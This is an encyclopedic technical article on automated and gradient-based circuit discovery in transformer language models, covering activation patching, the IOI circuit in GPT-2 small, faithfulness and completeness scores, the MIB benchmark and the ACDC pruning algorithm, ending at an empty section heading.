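# Automated and gradient-based circuit discovery in language models

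## What a circuit is and what an automated search needs

A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers first found circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on one behaviour in one small model. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to do part of that work. The algorithm takes a model and a set of prompts and returns the parts of the network that the behaviour depends on. Many of these algorithms use gradients, the derivatives also used in training, to estimate the results of thousands of experiments at once.

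### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The final step converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

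Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the wiring between these parts in the form that later circuit work adopted. Every head and MLP block reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output to that sum. The stream does no processing of its own. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the dependence out in full. If y₀ is the embedding and yⱼ is the output of component j, then component i computes

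yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + Σ yⱼ), summed over every component j upstream of i.

Each term in the sum is an edge from one node to another. Any earlier node can therefore feed any later one directly, however many layers separate them, but heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not feed each other. This simplified description leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the sum before each node reads it. Elhage and colleagues omit this step because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights.

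In the circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) analysed, long-range edges, which bypass at least one layer, made up 62.2% of all edges in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in the larger Pythia-410m. The share is higher in the larger model partly because a deeper model has more long-range edges to choose from.

The usual test case is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. That number depends on a convention, used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), that gives each of a head's three inputs its own set of incoming edges. Two of these inputs, the query and the key, together determine which positions the head attends to, and the third, the value, determines what it carries over. With the layers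 numbered l = 0 to 11, the nodes upstream of layer l are the embedding and 13 components (12 heads and one MLP block) from each earlier layer, or 1 + 13l in all.

| Receiving node | Incoming edges in layer l | Total over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × (1 + 13l) | 36 × 870 = 31,320 |
| MLP block, which also reads the 12 heads of its own layer | 13 × (l + 1) | 13 × 78 = 1,014 |
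| Output | not applicable | 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 |
| All | | 32,491 |

Other conventions give very different totals for the same model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) lists 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small, which matches the total if all the heads in a layer share a single input (870 + 1,014 + 157). A circuit with "1% of the edges" has about 20 edges under this convention, but about 325 if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. With separate inputs, the count also rises steeply with model size. Bhaskar and colleagues give 3,872,820 edges for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small.

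### Activation patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a node or an edge matters by changing it and observing the output. The standard experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts. For indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt might be "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to", which the model should complete with "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "Sally". Hanna and colleagues used this kind of corruption because it leaves the two original names about equally likely.

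1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation under test, for example the output of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored value. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered residual stream.
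4. Record the logit difference again. The change from step 2 is the effect of patching that head on this pair.

The researcher averages the effect over many prompt pairs and repeats the procedure for every component. For scale, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

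Patching an edge is narrower. To test the edge from u to v, one replaces u's output only where it enters the input of v, and every other node still receives the ordinary value. The same operation allows a test of a whole circuit at once. Each node v receives

Σ [ iₑ · z_u + (1 − iₑ) · z′_u ], summed over all edges e = (u, v),

where z_u is the output of u in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and iₑ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful.

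Patching in this direction is one form of ablation, which means removing a component's information. The forms differ in what replaces it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. Mean ablation substitutes an average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same. The choice of set therefore matters. All IOI sentences repeat one name, so an average over them would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. Corrupted-input ablation, also called interchange or resample ablation, inserts the activation from a matched prompt, as in the steps above.

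Conmy and colleagues prefer the corrupted input, citing an argument that both zeros and means push a network into states it would never reach on real text. Hanna and colleagues are less worried about means and expect them to give similar results, but did not test this. There is some evidence that the choice can matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the corruption method could change the interpretation of a patching experiment, and offered tentative evidence that some corruptions push models out of distribution. Its experiments patched clean activations into corrupted runs, the reverse of the direction described here. However, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

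### The manually found IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for IOI in GPT-2 small has since served as a reference for automated methods. It contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. They found it by working backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that directly affected the ones already found. In the example above, duplicate token heads act at the second "Mary", attend to the first, and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, supply the same signal by another route. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, here Mary) carry the signal to the last token and change the queries of three name mover heads, which then attend less to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to, "John", into the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and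 colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction and so limit the loss when the model is wrong.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, and the eight strongest were added to the circuit as its remaining class, the backup name movers. When some components compensate for the loss of others in this way, the effect is called self-repair. Its origin is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

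Self-repair is a problem for any search that tests one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare it to a logical OR. If either A or B is enough to produce the output, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so the search discards both. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run finds both, but it fails when the output needs A and B together. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair, because backups usually compensate for only part of the lost effect. They cite a figure of about 0.7, which leaves about 0.3 to detect, though the IOI name movers look like a harder case.

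The circuit is also incomplete by design. The 26 heads alone reach 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues left every MLP block intact. Knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these later blocks together made the model unable to do the task.

### From manual workflow to search

Conmy and colleagues examined how several teams had found circuits by hand and described a common three-step workflow. First, the researcher picks a behaviour, builds a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and chooses a metric. Second, the researcher chooses the size of the units that will serve as nodes, which fixes the graph. Third, the researcher runs a long series of patching experiments to remove as many nodes and edges as possible, usually working from the output towards the input. Researchers repeat these steps with altered datasets and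 different units until they are satisfied with the explanation.

Automated methods take over only the patching step. Bhaskar and colleagues state the problem those methods have to solve as an optimisation: among all subgraphs C of the full graph G that leave out at least a fraction c of the edges, find the one whose output distribution lies closest to that of the full model,

minimise E[ D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃) ) ] subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c,

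where x and x̃ are the clean and corrupted prompts and D is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence. Trying every subgraph is out of the question, since 32,491 edges allow 2³²⁴⁹¹ of them. Most edges seem to be irrelevant to any one behaviour, which gives a search something to exploit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the settings of a search on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and only 464 edges ever entered a circuit.

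The researcher makes all the other choices, and they affect the result. The clearest example is the choice of corrupted prompt, because patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In the "Sally" pair above, the prompts are identical up to the second clause. Information in GPT-2 flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so every activation in the first clause is the same in both runs, and patching it has exactly zero effect. The previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit act in that clause, just after the first mention of the repeated name. No search algorithm can detect their contribution there from "Sally" pairs alone. Wang and colleagues could detect it because they replaced all the names.

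The choice of metric also affects what the search finds. Conmy and colleagues' searches did not recover the negative heads when they optimised for logit difference, which is unsurprising because removing those heads improves the score. The researcher also decides how large a circuit to accept, and afterwards has to work out what each surviving node does. Atkinson and Prakash's course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), divide the work between researcher and algorithm in the same way. Atkinson adds that Conmy and colleagues' algorithm matters less to him than their framing of circuit discovery as a task that can be automated and checked against known circuits.

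### Granularity

Heads and MLP blocks are the usual nodes because there are few of them. In the five models that Li and Subramani compared on six tasks, the number of these components ranged from 234 to 1,188. Circuits built from them were stable across prompts for the same task. At one representative setting, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit came from components that recurred across those prompts. But much the same components appeared in the circuits for every task, and ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. A whole MLP block is probably too large a unit to separate one mechanism from another.

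When the nodes are individual MLP neurons, the graph has 229,376 to 350,208 nodes in the same models, and the result reverses. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but the recurring neurons covered a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for any one prompt. There are also far more nodes to score and interpret. Sparse features are directions in activation space that an auxiliary network learns so that few are active at a time. They are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they depend on how well the auxiliary network reconstructs the original activations. Preliminary evidence from Li and Subramani suggests that circuits of sparse features do not restore both consistency and specificity either.

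Units of any size can also be separated by token position. Wang and colleagues worked with heads at particular positions, but most automated methods merge all positions into one node. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two errors that this merging causes. An edge that raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another can have a total effect near zero, so the search misses it. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the first error, they used gradient estimates of the patching effects to rank the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once letting effects cancel across positions and once not. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking method to different samples of the data.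 A similar comparison for the second error gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

Treating each position separately makes the graph much larger. On a prompt of 15 tokens, 32,491 edges become 487,365, not counting the new edges for attention between positions. But the circuits can be far smaller. On Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The harder requirement is that a position must mean the same thing in every prompt. Sentences from a single template meet this requirement, but ordinary text does not, because the same role can be filled by one word ("war") or two ("Black Plague"). Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema that divides each prompt into spans with a common role, such as "subject", and treat each span as one position. They had a language model write the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful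 as those from schemas designed by people.

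## How a discovered circuit is scored

A search algorithm returns some subgraph for any set of prompts and any size limit, whether or not the behaviour depends on that subgraph. Researchers therefore test the result with further ablations, removing either the rest of the model or the circuit itself. To validate their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues set out three criteria on which most later scores build: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

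### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the metric for the behaviour, usually the logit difference, averaged over a test set. Its value is m(M) for the full model and m(∅) after ablation of every component. After ablation of everything outside the circuit C it is m(C), and after ablation of the circuit alone it is m(M∖C). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these normalised definitions:

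faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

On both scales, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better. For example, if the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model and −0.5 for the fully ablated one, a circuit that reaches 2.5 on its own has a faithfulness of 3/4 = 0.75. If the model without the circuit still reaches 0.5, the completeness is 1/4 = 0.25.

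Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit for a three-person variant of IOI scored −0.85 on that variant, which is worse than ablating everything. A score above 1, called overshoot, means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model. This happens when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

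Papers use different formulas for faithfulness, so their scores are comparable only if the formulas match. Wang and colleagues measured it as the absolute difference between the model and the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the KL divergence, for which 0 is best, and reports the circuit's accuracy separately as "sufficiency".

### Minimality and the conflict between the criteria

The simplest measure of minimality is the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues used a stricter criterion. For every node v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other circuit nodes such that removing both v and K gives a substantially different logit difference from removing K alone. Every head in their circuit passed, though some barely did, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

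Their toy example shows why K is removed first. In it, a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness (0 is best) | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ together | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Faithfulness does not distinguish C₁ from the larger circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂. Choosing the smaller circuit would select C₁, although the model uses both C₁ and C₂. Testing the larger circuit's nodes one at a time does not help, because self-repair makes each node look unnecessary. Removing C₂ first shows that the nodes of C₁ matter.

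Wang and colleagues' original definition of completeness is stricter than the ratio above. It requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K performs like the full model without K. The ratio covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. Their 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only some of them. They found no large gap between the circuit and the model when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit that omitted the backup and negative heads was less complete but scored better on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46.

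### MIB's circuit track

Until 2025, most teams evaluated their circuits with their own tasks and formulas. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the models, tasks and corrupted prompts so that others could compare discovery methods. Its circuit track covers four models and six tasks (counting subtasks separately), combined into twelve model-task pairings.

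| Task | Models | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 4 |
| Addition of numbers with up to two digits | Llama-3.1 8B | 1 |
| Subtraction of such numbers | Llama-3.1 8B | 1 |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 3 |
| School science questions, easy set | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 2 |
| School science questions, challenge set | Llama-3.1 8B | 1 |

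Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small only on IOI because it answers at most 10% of the questions correctly on any other task, which leaves little behaviour to explain. They left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic tasks because these models split numbers into single digits. Each task has a public test set and a private one, and users can evaluate on the private set only by submitting their circuits. For IOI, the private set has names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

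Circuits made of nodes, edges or neurons need a common measure of size. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the dimensions of a node's output vector, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge. Selecting a whole node therefore adds many edges at once to the circuit's measured size.

MIB scores a method on a series of circuits instead of one. The method supplies circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of each. If k is the proportion of edges, the two summary scores are

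CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, so Mueller and colleagues introduced CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour and CMD for reproducing everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

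### Overshoot and the weight of large circuits

MIB approximates each integral with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends, then adds the results. With only three sizes, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the calculation takes a few lines.

| Method | f at 0.1 | f at 0.5 | f at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
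| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

For B, the CPR is 0.4 × (0 + 2)/2 + 0.5 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1.15. B's faithfulness scores differ from 1 by 1, 1 and 0, so its CMD is 0.4 × (1 + 1)/2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.65. Method B has the higher CPR even though method A finds a perfect circuit with a tenth of the edges, while B recovers nothing at that size and doubles the model's logit difference at a larger one.

Real scores show the same effect on a larger scale. A method that matched the full model at all ten sizes would have a CPR of almost exactly 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for its method, which ranked first on MIB's leaderboard at the time. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that overshoot accounted for most of the CPR lead of that method's node-level circuits. A score that high supports the claim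 that the selected components promote the answer, but it is poor evidence that they reproduce the model's computation.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at one size can outweigh failure at another. CPR also gives small circuits little weight because it integrates over the fraction of edges on a linear scale. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges and together span only about a tenth of the range, while the interval from 50% to 100% makes up half of it. A random ordering of the components typically has a faithfulness near 0 with half the edges and necessarily 1 with all of them, so the last interval alone gives it a CPR of about 0.25. By the same arithmetic, its CMD is about 0.75, and the random circuits in MIB scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

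### Scores on a logarithmic scale

Two papers from 2026 replace the linear size scale with a logarithmic one. The step from 0.1% to 1% of the components then counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%.

Compactness, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduced, also replaces the logit difference with an accuracy. At each size k, A(k) is the share of prompt pairs for which the circuit gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. Compactness is the average of A over log k:

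compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) · [A(kᵢ) + A(kᵢ₊₁)]/2, divided by (log kₙ − log k₁).

A cannot exceed 1, so making a right answer more extreme does not increase it. However, A does not reflect effects too small to change which answer ranks first.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep the faithfulness curve but cap it at 1. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) for a curve h is

CRS = Σ wⱼ · min{1, h(ℓⱼ)} / Σ wⱼ,

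where ℓⱼ is the j-th circuit size and the weight wⱼ is the local spacing of the sizes on a logarithmic scale. In the example above, the weights are about 1.61, 1.15 and 0.69. Method A scores 1 and method B about 0.53, the reverse of their order by CPR.

The choice of metric can also change which method ranks higher on real circuits. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a method that recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward with one that recovered nothing below about 1% of the components and then overshot. The second method was ahead on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and marginally ahead on CMD (0.05 to 0.06), but the first was ahead on CRS (0.76 to 0.59). Because of its cap, CRS neither rewards nor penalises overshoot. A method with f = 2 at all three sizes in the example would have a perfect CRS and a CMD of 0.9, so it makes sense to report CRS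 and CMD together.

### Necessity and task specificity

All of these summaries describe what a circuit can do without the rest of the model. To measure how much the model loses without the circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define "kill":

kill = [m(M) − m(M∖C)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

The kill score equals 1 minus the normalised completeness score if both use the same ablation method. A kill score of 1 means patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component.

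High kill can have an uninteresting cause. Some components serve many tasks, and removing them damages all of those tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore apply the same ablation to other tasks and subtract the average damage:

net = min{1, kill} − average over the other tasks of max{0, kill on that task}.

For example, a circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and of 0.5, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others has a net of 0.9 − 0.6/4 = 0.75. The −0.2 counts as zero so that an accidental improvement on one task doesn't cancel damage to another. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, because it ranked mostly the same heads at the top for different tasks.

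It is also easy to find a circuit whose ablation lowers performance. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the model performed badly without the circuit regardless of the discovery method used, although the circuits differed clearly in faithfulness. A subgraph and its complement can both fail, since each may lack something the other has. To control for circuit size, *MechRL* (2026) adds the requirement that a random subgraph with the same number of edges be unfaithful. If the random subgraph is faithful, the circuit's score may reflect only how much of the model it retains.

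### Tests of the circuit hypothesis

A score has no built-in threshold for what counts as a good circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. The circuit hypothesis is that language models carry out their capabilities mainly through small subnetworks. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is rejected only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely if it were true. The table lists the five null hypotheses with the settings Shi and colleagues used.

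| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs | do not reject it |
| Independence | The score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the full model's score | do not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given circuit edge changes the score more than removing a useless edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | do not reject it for any edge |
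| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in less than 90% of comparisons | reject it |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more harm than knocking out a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | reject it |

The minimality test requires useless edges, but nobody can identify these in advance. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume the path contributes nothing, and remove one of the new edges. Because they test many edges, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

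In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a pass means only that the data did not contradict that hypothesis. With few prompts, a flawed circuit could pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often flawed circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. A circuit passes the other two tests only if the data provide evidence in its favor, but the difficulty of these tests depends on the random circuits used for comparison.

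They examined six published circuits. Two belonged to transformers compiled from short programs, whose correct circuits are known, and these passed all three ideal tests. People had found the other four in trained models. Two of these came from very small models: one for repeating an earlier sequence, which passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python docstrings, which passed minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests, but were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

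Shi and colleagues then removed more and more edges from these two circuits, starting with those that had mattered least on their own. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without much effect on faithfulness. This may be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every IOI head matters, because a head can matter even if some of its edges do not.

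All four circuits passed the partial necessity test against random circuits from the rest of the model. However, when Shi and colleagues used corrupted inputs for the ablation, knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. The anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Why a faithful circuit may not be the mechanism in use

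To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate nearly the whole model, which may change how the remaining components behave. In IOI, for example, the backup heads take over when researchers ablate the three name movers. The subgraph containing everything except the name movers is therefore highly faithful, although it lacks the heads that normally do most of the copying.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without hers, so a test that only removes her throw finds no effect. Similarly, patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, which wrongly ranks the backups higher. When the experimenters held components downstream of the patch at their clean values so they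 could not compensate, the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

More than one circuit can also score highly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran Conmy and colleagues' search, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, and obtained substantially different circuits. If two such circuits are equally faithful, we can't tell from faithfulness alone which one the model relies on, or whether it uses both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that redundancy makes strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve, and that components outside a circuit may still handle unusual inputs. Averaging can also hide differences from the model on ordinary inputs, because a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and falls short on the other half can have a faithfulness of exactly 1.

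One direct check for redundancy is to delete the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive, and found no strong second circuit. That makes a complete backup circuit less likely, but the second search uses the same kind of method as the first, so it could miss the same components.

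## Greedy edge pruning with ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the patching step of the manual workflow. It removes one edge at a time and measures how much the output changes. The algorithm is called greedy because it decides on each edge without looking ahead and never revisits the decision.

### The algorithm

The researcher supplies the full graph G, a set of clean prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt, and a threshold τ > 0. H is the subgraph that remains at any point in the search.

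1. Set H equal to G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the embedding last.
3. Take the next node v in this order and pick one of the edges that enter it, w → v.
4. Let H_new be H without that edge. Run the clean prompts through H_new, with every missing edge carrying its value from the corrupted run.
5. Compute D(G‖H_new), the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of H_new, averaged over the prompts. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge permanently by setting H equal to H_new. Otherwise keep it.
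6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other edges into v, then move on to the next node. After the last node, return H.

The algorithm stores the corrupted activations once at the start, so each test needs only one new pass over the clean prompts. It works from output to input, as most manual searches do, so it also removes edges into heads that no longer affect the output. Once it has deleted every edge that leaves a head, deleting the edges that enter the head changes nothing, so they all fall below the threshold.

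### Why KL divergence

Step 5 could instead use the logit difference, deleting an edge whenever doing so lowers the logit difference by less than τ. ACDC would then accept every deletion that raises the logit difference, so the final circuit's logit difference could be far above the full model's. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues obtained circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

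They also tried rewarding circuits for matching the model's logit difference. This was unstable, and in one run the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The search deletes a helpful edge when the subgraph's logit difference is above the model's, because the deletion brings it closer to the target, but keeps the same edge when the difference is below the model's. The result therefore depends heavily on when the search reaches each edge.

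KL divergence avoids this problem because it is zero only when the two distributions match. It also doesn't require the researcher to name a right and a wrong answer. To compare the metrics, Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges of manually found circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Switching from KL divergence to the task metric lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.59 on IOI and from 0.85 to 0.46 on Greater-Than. On the docstring task, where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the scores were almost the same (0.98 and 0.97). Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence as the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

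### What the threshold controls

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. The final KL divergence is the sum of all the accepted changes, so many deletions that each add slightly less than τ can make it large. Two of Conmy and colleagues' searches on the docstring task, in a graph of 1,377 edges, show this effect.

| Threshold τ | Edges kept | Final KL divergence | Final KL divergence ÷ τ |
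|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 66 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | about 13 |

A higher threshold gives a smaller and less faithful circuit, but researchers can't tell in advance how small or how faithful it will be. To get a particular size or faithfulness, they have to run the search at several thresholds and choose among the results.

### Redundant edges and search order

Suppose that edges A → C and B → C carry the same signal, and that either is enough for node C to function. Removing either edge first raises the KL divergence by 0.01, and then removing the other raises it by a further 0.80. With τ = 0.05, the search removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.

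| Order | First test | Second test | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A → C costs 0.01, so it goes | B → C now costs 0.80, so it stays | B → C |
| B, then A | B → C costs 0.01, so it goes | A → C now costs 0.80, so it stays | A → C |

Both circuits have a KL divergence of 0.01, so they are equally faithful, but neither is complete. The search keeps one of the two edges because deletions are permanent. If it restored each edge before testing the next, removing either one would increase the KL divergence by 0.01, and the search would remove both. A threshold below 0.01 would keep both, along with every other edge that has an effect of that size.

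Conmy and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in a one-layer toy transformer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of two heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and ACDC kept only one of the two heads. Order also mattered in one of their experiments on a trained two-layer model. The task was induction, in which a model that has read "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" continues with "ley". They got better circuits by testing the heads within each layer in increasing order of their index instead of the usual decreasing order. The later results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggest the problem extends beyond induction.

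One response is to try several orders. The search in *LAWFUL* (2026) first adds components one at a time until the circuit recovers a fixed share of the model's score. It then prunes the circuit in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. Trying several orders makes a needlessly large circuit less likely, but it does not recover redundant parts. In the example above, every order leaves a circuit of one edge.

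*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the test. For each edge, it adds the change in output from the usual test to the change from a reverse test, which patches the clean value into a corrupted run and can detect both of two interchangeable inputs. If restoring either A → C or B → C changes the output by 0.80, adding the 0.01 from the usual test gives a total of 0.81, and both edges stay regardless of the order.

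Ablating circuits found with the combined test damaged GPT-2 small more than ablating circuits of the same size found with the standard test, so the new circuits were more complete. They also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs disagreed on about 22 fewer edges on average than with the standard test. Faithfulness hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show a practical advantage.

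They also used the two tests to classify edges, treating an edge found only by the reverse test as one of several interchangeable inputs to a node. In the IOI circuit, such inputs almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, S-inhibition heads received interchangeable signals from several induction heads. But the classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, edges that both should find are found by only one.

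### How small the result is guaranteed to be

A single pass does not guarantee that every remaining edge is necessary. An edge whose removal worsened the metric by more than τ when tested may have a smaller effect after later deletions, but ACDC does not retest it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a similar greedy search that deletes a component whenever the circuit as a whole remains faithful. Repeating the pass until no single component can be deleted guarantees that each remaining component is individually necessary, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components, reaching about a billion for 32,491 edges.

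Even then, the circuit may contain a group of parts that could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which three components output b, a and a, and the network combines them with exclusive or. The two copies of a cancel out, so the result is b. Removing one copy breaks the output, but removing both leaves it intact.

One pass is enough to rule out such groups if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Wang and colleagues' results on IOI suggest that this condition can fail in language models, since adding the negative and backup heads made their circuit less faithful. If the error tolerance were set between the two circuits' errors, the smaller circuit would count as faithful and the larger one would not. Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms only on small vision models.

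### Negative heads and compiled models

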